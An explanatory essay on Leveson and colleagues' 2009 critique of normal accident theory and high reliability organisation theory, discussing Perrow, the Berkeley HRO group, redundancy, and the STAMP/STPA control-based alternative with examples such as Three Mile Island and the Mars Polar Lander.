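# Leveson and colleagues' critique of normal accident and high reliability theory, and its use in AI safety

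## What are the two theories of accidents, and what did the 2009 paper set out to do?

Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are the two best-known sociological accounts of safety in hazardous technology. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, arguing that accidents are inevitable in systems of a certain design. High reliability theory grew out of fieldwork by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, on high reliability organisations (HROs), which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. In 2009 Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll criticised both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, published in *Organization Studies*, and proposed a third approach from engineering. Writers on AI safety have since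 applied the critique to AI companies.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Perrow's theory began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Perrow recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection system, as they had been trained to, which made matters worse. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could mislead the operators, or that the zirconium in the reactor could react with water. More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks the rest might have melted too, releasing a large amount of radioactivity,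 if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen the problem afresh. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", whom others had blamed. *High reliability organizations* (2019) picks out this verdict as typical of Perrow's book.

Perrow's argument starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail, which is why engineers add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and training did not cover, and they defeat these safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident. In the much more common component failure accident, parts fail in a sequence that people could have foreseen and prevented. System accidents are rare, but Perrow calls them normal because the possibility of them is inherent in the system. He does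 not count the Challenger space shuttle accident, the Bhopal chemical release, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because he thinks designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

Two properties make a system prone to accidents of this kind. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to interact in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand at the time. Perrow's signs of it include equipment packed close together, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, and operators who must infer what is happening from indirect information. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex, unlike an assembly line, where a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a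 disturbance in one spreads quickly, leaving little time or slack to respond. The steps of a tightly coupled process cannot wait or change order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and substitutes exist only where the designers provided them.

Perrow treated the two properties as independent of each other and placed whole industries on a chart with one property along each axis. Some of his placements:

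| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Only the combination of complexity and tight coupling makes system accidents inevitable. A system's place on the chart can also change. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow air lanes were feasible, and that almost all the systems that started out both complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler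 or more loosely coupled. Cost often keeps designers from making such changes. He contrasts Canadian reactors, reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient, with American ones that utilities scaled up from a smaller and safer naval design.

Managers of a system with both properties also face an organisational problem. Tight coupling calls for centralised control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both, and he found that managers of risky systems usually centralised too much. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. He therefore advised that, where the potential for catastrophe is great enough, society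 should abandon such systems, scale them back sharply, or rebuild them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

In Perrow's view, adding safeguards does not solve the problem. The standard safeguard is redundancy, which means duplicating parts or people so that one can do the job if another fails. Perrow argued that redundancy makes a system more complex and encourages people to take risks, and that extra safety devices can start accidents themselves. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium fitted as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

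### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began their work at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, and the organisational theorist Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that their project began with organisations that were prone to fail but had not. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, lists the first three: the air traffic control system of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the peacetime flight operations of a US Navy carrier group with two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Bourrier says the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant came later, but Roberts counts it among the original three.

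The group chose its cases in advance because they met a set of criteria, then watched them at work, rather than sampling organisations and testing which were highly reliable. Rochlin set out the criteria in 1993. Society lets such an organisation operate only if it stays reliable or safe, yet also expects high performance from it. The organisation cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity, and it cannot rely on trial and error, because its first error might leave it no chance to try again. Roberts had earlier proposed a simpler test, counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the count reaches tens of thousands, the organisation is highly reliable. Rochlin worried that calling an organisation highly reliable suggested it had reached a fixed standard, and he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

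The HRO researchers reported that the organisations were hierarchical in routine work, but that in emergencies and at busy times decisions moved to whoever had the expertise, whatever their rank. Managers monitored and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. This was the researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma, and if it works, an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, summarises it as centralising the premises on which people decide, for instance through shared training and goals, so that the decisions themselves can be local.

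The researchers also viewed redundancy much more favorably than Perrow did. They found it in both equipment, such as backup computers, and people. Carriers used a "buddy system" in which one crew member watched another's work. At least three people shared control over setting the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversaw them. Crews had twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones, so that a warning could get through by more than one route.

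In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five hallmarks, which have become the most widely quoted version of the theory. Preoccupation with failure means treating small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong. Reluctance to simplify means not settling for the easy explanation of an event. Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what is happening at the front line, and commitment to resilience means being able to contain and recover from errors that get through. The fifth hallmark goes by several names. Haavik gives the 1999 wording as "underspecification of structures", Leveson and colleagues call it "deference to experience", and Roberts, describing the Berkeley findings, writes of deference to expertise. The underlying idea, as on the carrier deck, is that problems should move to the people who know most about them.

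### Pessimists and optimists

Bourrier credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with turning these two bodies of work into a debate. Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and asked which theory better explained each one. He called Perrow's theory pessimistic and the Berkeley one optimistic, presented them as contradictory on crucial points, and concluded that the pessimistic theory was stronger. He also added two reasons to Perrow's for expecting accidents. People in organisations have limited capacity to process what is going on around them, and groups within an organisation pursue their own interests, so training suffers and people learn nothing from past accidents or draw the wrong lessons.

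La Porte and Perrow disagreed about whether their theories were rivals. In a special issue of the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994, La Porte rejected the idea that the HRO work competed with Perrow's and described it as a follow-up. Perrow disagreed, though he later called the HRO approach only "a somewhat competing theory". He also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the organisations they studied to judge them objectively. La Porte had a point, because explaining why certain accidents cannot be ruled out is a different task from explaining how some organisations avoid most of them. But Bourrier reports that the Berkeley group had been drawn to organisations with fewer normal accidents than Perrow's theory predicted, which is hard to see as anything but a test of that theory. Perrow and Sagan relied largely on documents written after the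 event, so they mostly saw systems going wrong, whereas the Berkeley group observed ordinary operations and mostly saw them going right.

### The 2009 paper

Fifteen years after that exchange, Leveson and colleagues wrote that they were frustrated to find no systematic way to settle the matter. They ask whether a plane crash shows that Perrow is right, or whether the long decline in plane crashes shows that the HRO researchers are. Sagan's near misses could count as evidence that the United States had been lucky with its nuclear weapons or that the weapons were well defended. Leveson and colleagues argue that the two camps "talked around each other" because neither had defined its key concepts carefully or separated things that engineers keep apart. They think better definitions and a systems approach from engineering could turn the debate into "a more productive three-way conversation".

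Most of the authors came from engineering. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and of engineering systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trained as a computer scientist and became known for her work on system safety. Dulac and Marais earned doctorates in aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. Carroll, a professor at MIT's management school with a doctorate in social psychology, had studied organisational safety in nuclear power and health care.

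The critique was already some years old when the journal article appeared in 2009. Marais's 2005 doctoral thesis, which Leveson supervised and for which Carroll was on the committee, has sections on the two theories that draw on a joint paper from 2004. Leveson's *The Need for New Paradigms in Safety Engineering* (2009) lists the four-author article as forthcoming under an earlier title, "Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations", with a subtitle that called for an alternative approach. A manuscript with the same main title, by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), also circulates, without Carroll's name. It is considerably harsher on HRO research. Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue there that Perrow at least recognises how difficult complex systems are, while HRO research oversimplifies the problem and some of its recommendations "could even lead to accidents". The journal article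 keeps many of the same examples but drops that warning from its opening and credits both schools with important contributions. Long passages of the manuscript match the 2005 thesis almost word for word, so its later date is not evidence that their position hardened after 2009. The most severe quotations of the critique often come from the manuscript, but the article is the better guide to what all four authors were willing to put their names to.

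Leveson and colleagues argue that both theories rest on vague definitions, especially of complexity and coupling. They fault Perrow for classifying whole industries instead of individual designs, and for comparing the industries' risks without holding constant the hazard, meaning the system state that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. In their view, he is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy as the main way to make a system safer, while the HRO researchers are too optimistic because they generalise from a few organisations with stable, well-understood technology and little conflict between safety and other goals. Leveson and colleagues also say that both camps confuse reliability, which describes whether a component meets its specification, with safety, which is a property of the whole system. They still call Perrow's identification of complexity and coupling as marks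 of high-risk design a "substantial and important" contribution, and they praise both schools for drawing attention to organisations' role in accidents. They propose STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as an alternative. In this model, developed by Leveson, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour.

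## Does the paper refute normal accident theory and HRO theory?

Leveson and colleagues expose weaknesses in both theories but refute neither. Their criticism of HRO theory is stronger, because it weakens the case for using descriptions of safe organisations as advice for others. Their case against Perrow relies on accident records that his theory can accommodate, perhaps too easily.

### Perrow's chart and the accident record

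Perrow's chart classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues reason that such industries should therefore have more accidents than others, but find that they don't. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining, which is fairly low on the chart, has historically been very dangerous. Oil refineries and chemical plants also have high accident rates, and Leveson and colleagues count them as manufacturing, which Perrow placed near the bottom.

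The last two examples do little to undermine Perrow's theory. His chart has a separate entry for chemical plants, in the same corner as nuclear plants, so he would expect their poor record. He writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the usual accident in mining is a preventable component failure. His theory concerns only system accidents, which he thought were a small minority even in nuclear power. According to a review of *Normal Accidents* for an Ohio University course, Perrow judged that about 10% of the nuclear industry's roughly 3,000 yearly reports of safety events were accidents, meaning that the damage reached a whole subsystem or more, and that perhaps 5% to 10% of those accidents were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1% of the reports. An industry's total accident rate is therefore weak evidence for or against him. Counting system accidents separately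 would be a fairer test, but a difficult one. As Leveson and colleagues point out, system accidents differ from component failure accidents only in that nobody could have anticipated the sequence, and investigators have to judge that afterwards.

The nuclear weapons record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Perrow wrote that "normal" was "not a statement of frequency", in a passage reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a collection of extracts from the book. He compared such accidents to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. Suppose the chance of an accidental detonation somewhere in the world were 1% every year, independently of other years. The chance of 60 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%, yet the chance of at least one in 500 years would exceed 99%. Sixty clean years do count against much higher risks,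 since at 5% a year the chance of such a run is below 5%. But they barely distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from a negligible one. Perrow made a similar argument about reactors. According to the Ohio review, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 of them came from plants of that size.

Under this defence, the word "inevitable" does not distinguish complex, tightly coupled systems from others unless Perrow also claims that their accident rates differ. Any constant risk above zero makes an accident practically certain if one waits long enough, whether a system is loosely or tightly coupled. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. No accident-free record rules out a future normal accident, and an analyst can draw the boundary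 of a system so that a given event does or does not count as one. Silvast and Kelman still think designers and operators should take the theory into account.

Leveson and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that Perrow classified whole industries. Designs within an industry differ, and engineers usually control how complex and how tightly coupled a design will be. Leveson and colleagues suggest that he generalised from American nuclear power, where one basic design prevailed for political reasons. They also say that spacecraft, which he called tightly coupled, have conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow did allow for some differences, since he compared Canadian reactors with American ones and treated complexity as a matter of degree. The Ohio review illustrates this by supposing that the systems most prone to system accidents might have 90% linear interactions where others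 have 99%. It adds that physics limits designers, because a reactor's fission products give off heat for days after it shuts down, and every design has to remove that heat. Leveson and colleagues themselves distinguish the natural process from the plant that engineers build around it. The dispute is over how much of the coupling designers can remove at a tolerable cost.

Perrow himself raised a deeper problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He admits that he may have inferred complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often each industry had system accidents. If air traffic control had few, for example, he would conclude that it "must" not be highly complex and tightly coupled, then look for evidence of that. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" and called for tests on other systems with more rigorous concepts. Leveson and colleagues propose classifying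 systems by their engineered features instead. Wolf and Berniker had already tried something similar in a 1999 study that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry. Perrow reports in an encyclopedia entry that the study supported his theory, but Leveson and colleagues do not discuss it.

Perrow's critics risk the same circularity. Leveson and colleagues say that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. If analysts call a system loosely coupled whenever it turns out to be safe, no safe system can count as evidence against Perrow's theory. Dulac and colleagues even write that the safety of the systems in the HRO studies "seems to support Perrow's arguments". Leveson and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they name features that anyone can check without accident statistics. Air traffic control divides the airspace into sectors that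 do not interact, limits the handoffs between them, keeps aircraft well apart and reserves parts of the sky for particular kinds of flight.

But Leveson and colleagues offer no scale for adding up such features, and some features could count either way. They list collision-warning devices among the features that keep air traffic loosely coupled, whereas Perrow's table of tendencies treats safeguards that designers have to plan in advance as a sign of tight coupling. To avoid circular reasoning, someone would have to rate designs for coupling before seeing their accident records.

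The charge that Perrow neglected consequences is half right. Leveson and colleagues say he defines an accident by damage to the system, so an event that killed hundreds of people but left the equipment intact would not count. They also object that his chart ignores hazard, even though a plant refining oil at high temperature is inherently more dangerous than one making teddy bears. The Ohio review, however, reports a broader definition, covering damage to "people or objects". It explains that Perrow sometimes treated people as parts of the system, as with a miner, and sometimes as outsiders.

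Elsewhere in the book Perrow gave deaths great weight. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes his division of victims into operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and fetuses and future generations. He counted more than 100 deaths among users as a catastrophe. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power partly because an accident could harm very large numbers of bystanders and people in future generations. However, the reviewer found a gap in Perrow's theory, which excludes "run of the mill pollution", such as that from a plant that slowly poisons its neighbours in normal operation.

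### Redundancy

Leveson and colleagues mostly agree with Perrow about the limits of redundancy. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two O-ring seals, so that the second could hold if the first failed. The people who decided to launch in cold weather relied partly on this backup, which made their decision worse by giving them too much confidence. But the first ring's failure led to the second's, and Haavik notes that both depended on the weather. Suppose each seal fails once in 100 launches. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 launches. But if cold disables both, the second seal adds almost no protection.

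Perrow had drawn on similar evidence from nuclear power. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that failures with a common cause came from adding complexity to designs. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

Leveson and colleagues disagree with Perrow about what engineers can do besides adding redundancy, which they rank among the least effective and most costly ways of making a system safe. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, loosen the coupling, or shape connectors so that a wire fits only the right socket. Many such measures add no complexity, and some reduce it. They are a good answer to the claim that every safeguard makes a complex system worse, though Perrow did not quite claim this, since he too wanted designers to loosen the coupling of risky systems. Dulac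 and colleagues concede that he provides "a clue as to how to design safer systems". They believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow put more weight on the efficiency that designers would lose.

Leveson and colleagues argue that the HRO researchers found redundancy so useful because they had different systems in mind from Perrow. Backups protect against random failures of single components, which caused the accidents that redundancy prevented in the loosely coupled systems of the HRO studies, but not against mistakes in the design of a complex system, which were Perrow's concern. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), which compares HRO theory with the later school of resilience engineering, adopts this point in a footnote as one possible reason why the older debate ended in deadlock.

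The critique does not fit all the HRO cases. Leveson and colleagues list aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting as the basis for the HRO argument. They leave out the Berkeley group's study of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which belongs in the category Perrow considered most dangerous, systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. Haavik (2021) describes the two theories as concerned with the same type of system.

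### Front-line judgment

In a crisis, front-line workers in an HRO take over decisions, but Leveson and colleagues doubt that these workers always know enough to make them. Operators have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances, but they have also frequently caused one by ignoring a sound procedure. People can usually tell the two cases apart only in hindsight.

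Leveson and colleagues consider the low-ranking sailor who can abort a carrier landing a special case. The sailor can decide in one direction only, towards a safe state, and the conditions for doing so are fairly simple. Carriers usually operate where there is little other traffic, so an aircraft that aborts its landing is unlikely to meet another. Pilots landing at a busy airport don't have that assurance, and Leveson and colleagues mention recent near misses in which a pilot broke off a landing to go around again and came too close to an aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway. They still want pilots to be free to go around. But neither the pilot nor an individual controller has the information to rule out a collision, so the remedy has to be new procedures, new runways or a different distribution of traffic.

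The comparison gives a useful test for local authority, which is whether the local action is safe whatever the rest of the system is doing. HRO researchers may not disagree. Leveson and colleagues want organisations to work out safe emergency responses centrally and train operators in them, which is close to the HRO idea of centralising the premises on which people base decisions. Training also has limits, as Three Mile Island showed. Leveson and colleagues accept that operators must sometimes depart from procedure, and say that operators then usually need information about the whole system.

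Bourrier raises the same difficulty from within the HRO tradition. In her studies of four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, she found frequent informal adjustments at some plants and very few at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant was organised. She asks how to tell adjustments that are good for safety from those that are bad for it.

### Special cases

Leveson and colleagues object that studying only organisations known to be safe is selecting on the dependent variable. Without comparable organisations that had accidents, nobody can tell whether practices such as the aircraft carriers' buddy system made the difference. Perrow complained of the reverse mistake in accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B at a plant that failed will blame them without looking at plants that had A and B and did not fail.

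Dulac and colleagues add that Roberts's test of high reliability is too easy to pass. Under that test, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. One can imagine a hazardous plant failing at any second of the day, so even a plant with daily deaths might qualify. They would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, and they say that aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

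Even if the practices did work, researchers observed them in unusual conditions. La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in HROs work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". People lack such knowledge in systems with Perrow's interactive complexity, so Dulac and colleagues conclude that the HRO researchers' own description rules out complex, tightly coupled systems. They contrast HROs with the space shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups. At any time, NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers to fly with problems that it had not fully resolved. Dulac and colleagues overstate their case a little when they turn "nearly full" knowledge into "perfect knowledge". La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in HROs feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything.

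The technology in these organisations was also stable. Leveson and colleagues say that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and that congestion grew as a result. Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, such as jet aircraft, angled flight decks and steam catapults. Companies that compete on innovation cannot change so slowly.

Safety also rarely conflicted with these organisations' other goals. In peacetime a carrier's flights are for training, and the Navy can cancel them in bad weather without major consequences. In wartime the speed of operations may matter more than the safety of the aircraft or even of the ship. NASA's managers said that safety came first, but before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 the agency gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International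 Space Station. Leveson and colleagues argue that ranking safety above other goals makes no sense in health care, because treating a patient and not treating one both carry risks.

SUBSAFE, a US Navy submarine programme, was the only organisation Leveson and colleagues found that clearly put safety above everything else and succeeded. It deals only with keeping water out of the hull and recovering if water gets in. In the programme's 45 years, the Navy had lost no submarine through a failure of hull integrity, though it had suffered losses of other kinds. Flooding always ruins the mission, so safety and performance hardly conflict. The Navy also has a strict chain of command and no market rivals, and the public does not see when a mission fails. Leveson and colleagues call the results astounding, but doubt that an organisation in a different environment could copy the programme without significant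 changes. SUBSAFE is also a single case that they noticed because it succeeded, so the selection problem applies to it too.

Bourrier gives the best answer to these objections, although her 2011 article never names the paper by Leveson and colleagues. She stresses that the Berkeley group chose its cases deliberately, using strict criteria, and never considered NASA an HRO. In her view, people who apply the term to any hazardous organisation corrupt its meaning. The group's founders also did not set out to give advice. Rochlin wrote in 1996 that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there". Others later turned the group's list of characteristics into minimum conditions for success, and organisations began to want the label for their public image. Hospitals took it up after a 1999 report on deaths from preventable medical errors.

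This answers much, but not all, of the criticism that the founders generalised too freely. One of their six areas of interest was whether they could derive principles for designing better systems. And although they chose safe organisations deliberately, that still leaves open whether the練practices made those organisations safe. Anyone who wants to adopt HRO practices today faces that problem, whatever the founders intended.

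### Perrow's silence and Hopkins's criticism

Neither Perrow nor the Berkeley researchers seem to have answered Leveson and colleagues directly, and most replies have been indirect, like Bourrier's. In 2009 Perrow published a short response to a different article, in which Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia tried to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. He saw little value in the attempt. He maintained that normal accidents are inevitable in certain systems whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices, and that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating. He also thought HRO theory could not explain the class of accidents that concerned him. His response does not address Leveson and colleagues' objections about vague definitions and the classification of whole industries.

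Others had made those objections before. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the theory applies to very few accidents, has ill-defined concepts and is wrong in some crucial respects. He also thought that adding ideas about power and group interests, as Sagan had, replaced the theory instead of extending it. In *Issues in safety science* (2014), Hopkins went further, writing that normal accident theory fails to explain any real accident. That claim is much harsher than anything in Leveson and colleagues, and it is hard to accept without another explanation of Three Mile Island. Haavik and colleagues also say that Hopkins, in a 2001 work, misread Perrow as interested only in technology and not in organisations.

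Hopkins's 2014 criticism of HRO theory adds to the problem of selection. He found it impossible to identify real organisations that qualify as HROs in order to test or refine the theory. If he is right, researchers cannot make the comparison that Leveson and colleagues find missing, because they have no agreed way to decide which organisations are HROs.

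## What does the paper propose instead, and does it work?

Leveson and colleagues propose that engineers and managers treat safety as a problem of control, because they think normal accident theory and high reliability theory both confuse safety with reliability. They offer methods for finding where control is missing. People who use these methods find many hazards, but independent tests have not consistently shown that the methods are more accurate than rival ones.

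### Reliability and safety

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson and colleagues define safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that meets its production targets every day while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. A plant that is never built is perfectly safe, but it is completely unreliable if judged by its mission of producing chemicals. Safety and reliability often conflict in milder ways. The US Navy could reduce accidents on aircraft carriers by letting only its most experienced pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but this would make the carriers much less useful for combat training.

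The distinction matters most in accidents where every part works. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, describes one at a chemical reactor in England that more reliable parts would not have prevented. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

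People can produce the same effect. Leveson and colleagues cite the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people made decisions about the ship's design and operation, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the person making it, but nobody saw how the decisions would combine.

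According to Leveson and colleagues, HRO researchers who write of a "culture of reliability" assume that there will be no accidents if every person and component works reliably. Leveson repeats this criticism in a more recent paper on health care. In *Safety-III*, she writes that firing a gun in an empty desert can be both reliable and safe, while firing it in a crowded mall is just as reliable but not safe. She concludes that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. That is a little too strong, since engineers also define reliability for given conditions. More accurately, reliability measures performance against a specification, and the specification may be wrong.

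When the Berkeley researchers wrote about reliability, they had in mind society's demand that certain organisations operate without failures, as Bourrier explains, rather than the engineers' sense of the word. Rochlin regretted the "high reliability" label and preferred "reliability-seeking". He warned in 1993 that it was "unusually dangerous" to assume that colleagues meant the same thing by "reliable".

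Rochlin had therefore seen the problem of definition 16 years before the article appeared. His alternative label doesn't solve it, because an organisation can seek reliability in every part and still miss a hazard that arises from how the parts interact. A better defence of the HRO researchers is that on the carriers, a sailor who aborts a landing makes landings less reliable but safer, so they were clearly interested in more than whether each part met its specification.

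### Safety as a problem of control

Accident investigators usually reconstruct a chain of events and look for the one that went wrong. Leveson objects that they have to choose where the chain starts and how to explain the connections between events. Before an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilot asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft toward mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for why the pilot typed "R" after requesting the Rozo approach, including that the pilot skipped a check and that the charts labelled the beacon differently from the computer. An analyst using STAMP instead asks what should have kept the aircraft out of danger and why it did not.

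In STAMP, safety is an emergent property, meaning it belongs to the whole system and not to any one part. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what surrounds it. Designers therefore express safety as constraints on how the parts behave together. For example, the power must be off whenever the access door to a high-power source is open, and air traffic control must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

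A safety control structure enforces these constraints. It is a hierarchy running from legislators and regulators through company managers to operators and machines, with each level constraining the one below. Instructions, standards and resources travel down, and feedback travels up. A company's managers might give a project its safety policy and budget, and receive risk assessments and incident reports in return. Leveson and colleagues draw one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them. An aircraft manufacturer, for instance, has to tell airlines what quality of maintenance it assumed in its safety analysis, and needs to hear from them how the aircraft perform.

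Each controller, whether a person or a computer, also needs a process model, which is a picture of the state of whatever it controls. Accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. A health minister who has received no reports of trouble with a town's water may believe the water is cleaner than it is. When two people share control, each may think the other is dealing with the problem.

Control structures also decay. In 1984 a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, became the worst industrial accident in history. Under pressure to cut costs, the plant's managers had done without refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. Together these decisions left the plant in a state where any slight error could cause a disaster, though no single one made it dangerous. Leveson follows Rasmussen in arguing that such drift is not random, because it comes from people looking for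 cheaper and faster ways to work. Organisations should therefore be able to predict where they will drift and guard against it.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 during its descent. In STAMP's terms, the onboard software was a controller and the descent engines carried out its commands. The safety constraint was that the engines had to keep slowing the lander until it reached the ground. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal for that equipment. But the software's designers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software's process model wrongly represented the lander as being on the ground, and the software shut down the engines. The lander was then about 130 feet up and would have hit the surface at about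 50 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

Leveson and colleagues say that no component failed, because the legs, the software and the engines all met their requirements. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) summarised the official reports differently, blaming missing code and inadequate software testing, among other things. Both descriptions can be true, since a program can lack a necessary line of code and still meet a specification that doesn't require it. But a manager who sees a coding fault will probably order more software tests, while one who sees a faulty interaction will check the software's requirements against how the legs behave.

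The cause is also less certain than the example suggests. According to congressional testimony reproduced in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found "compelling evidence" of early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it. The board considered six other failures plausible. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the review, discusses the project's decision to do without telemetry during entry, descent and landing. The lack of telemetry was also a gap in the control structure, because it left engineers on Earth without feedback about the landing.

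STPA is a procedure for finding such problems before an accident. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, set out its four steps. For the lander they might go as follows:

1. **Identify losses and hazards.** The loss is the destruction of the spacecraft. One hazard is that the lander is still in the air without enough thrust to slow it.
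2. **Model the control structure.** The analysts draw the software, the engines and the leg sensors, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. A fuller diagram would include the engineers and managers.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. If the software never gives the shutdown command, the engines will keep firing after touchdown and the lander may tip over. If it gives the command in mid-air, the lander will fall.
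4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts look for ways in which the software could come to give the command in mid-air. One is false feedback, such as a leg sensor that signals touchdown when the legs unfold. The software must therefore ignore signals from that movement.

An analyst who began by asking how each component might fail could easily overlook a sensor that was working normally. But the flaw is easy to find in hindsight. STPA would have prompted the right question, but the team would still have needed someone who knew about the spurious signals.

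### Reason's model and the meaning of "control"

Andrew Hopkins, who had also criticised both older theories, finds nothing wrong with STAMP but doubts that it is new. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, calls it "very similar" to the work of the British psychologist James Reason. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from front-line workers' mistakes and others from latent conditions, such as poor management decisions, which can lie dormant for years.

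In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson wrote that Reason merely reinvented the domino model, an older theory in which each event causes the next. Hopkins replies that in Reason's model the failure of one barrier does not cause the failure of the next, which normally holds. He also rejects Leveson's claims that Reason assumed a single root cause, emphasised human error, discounted systemic factors and overlooked causes that go back years.

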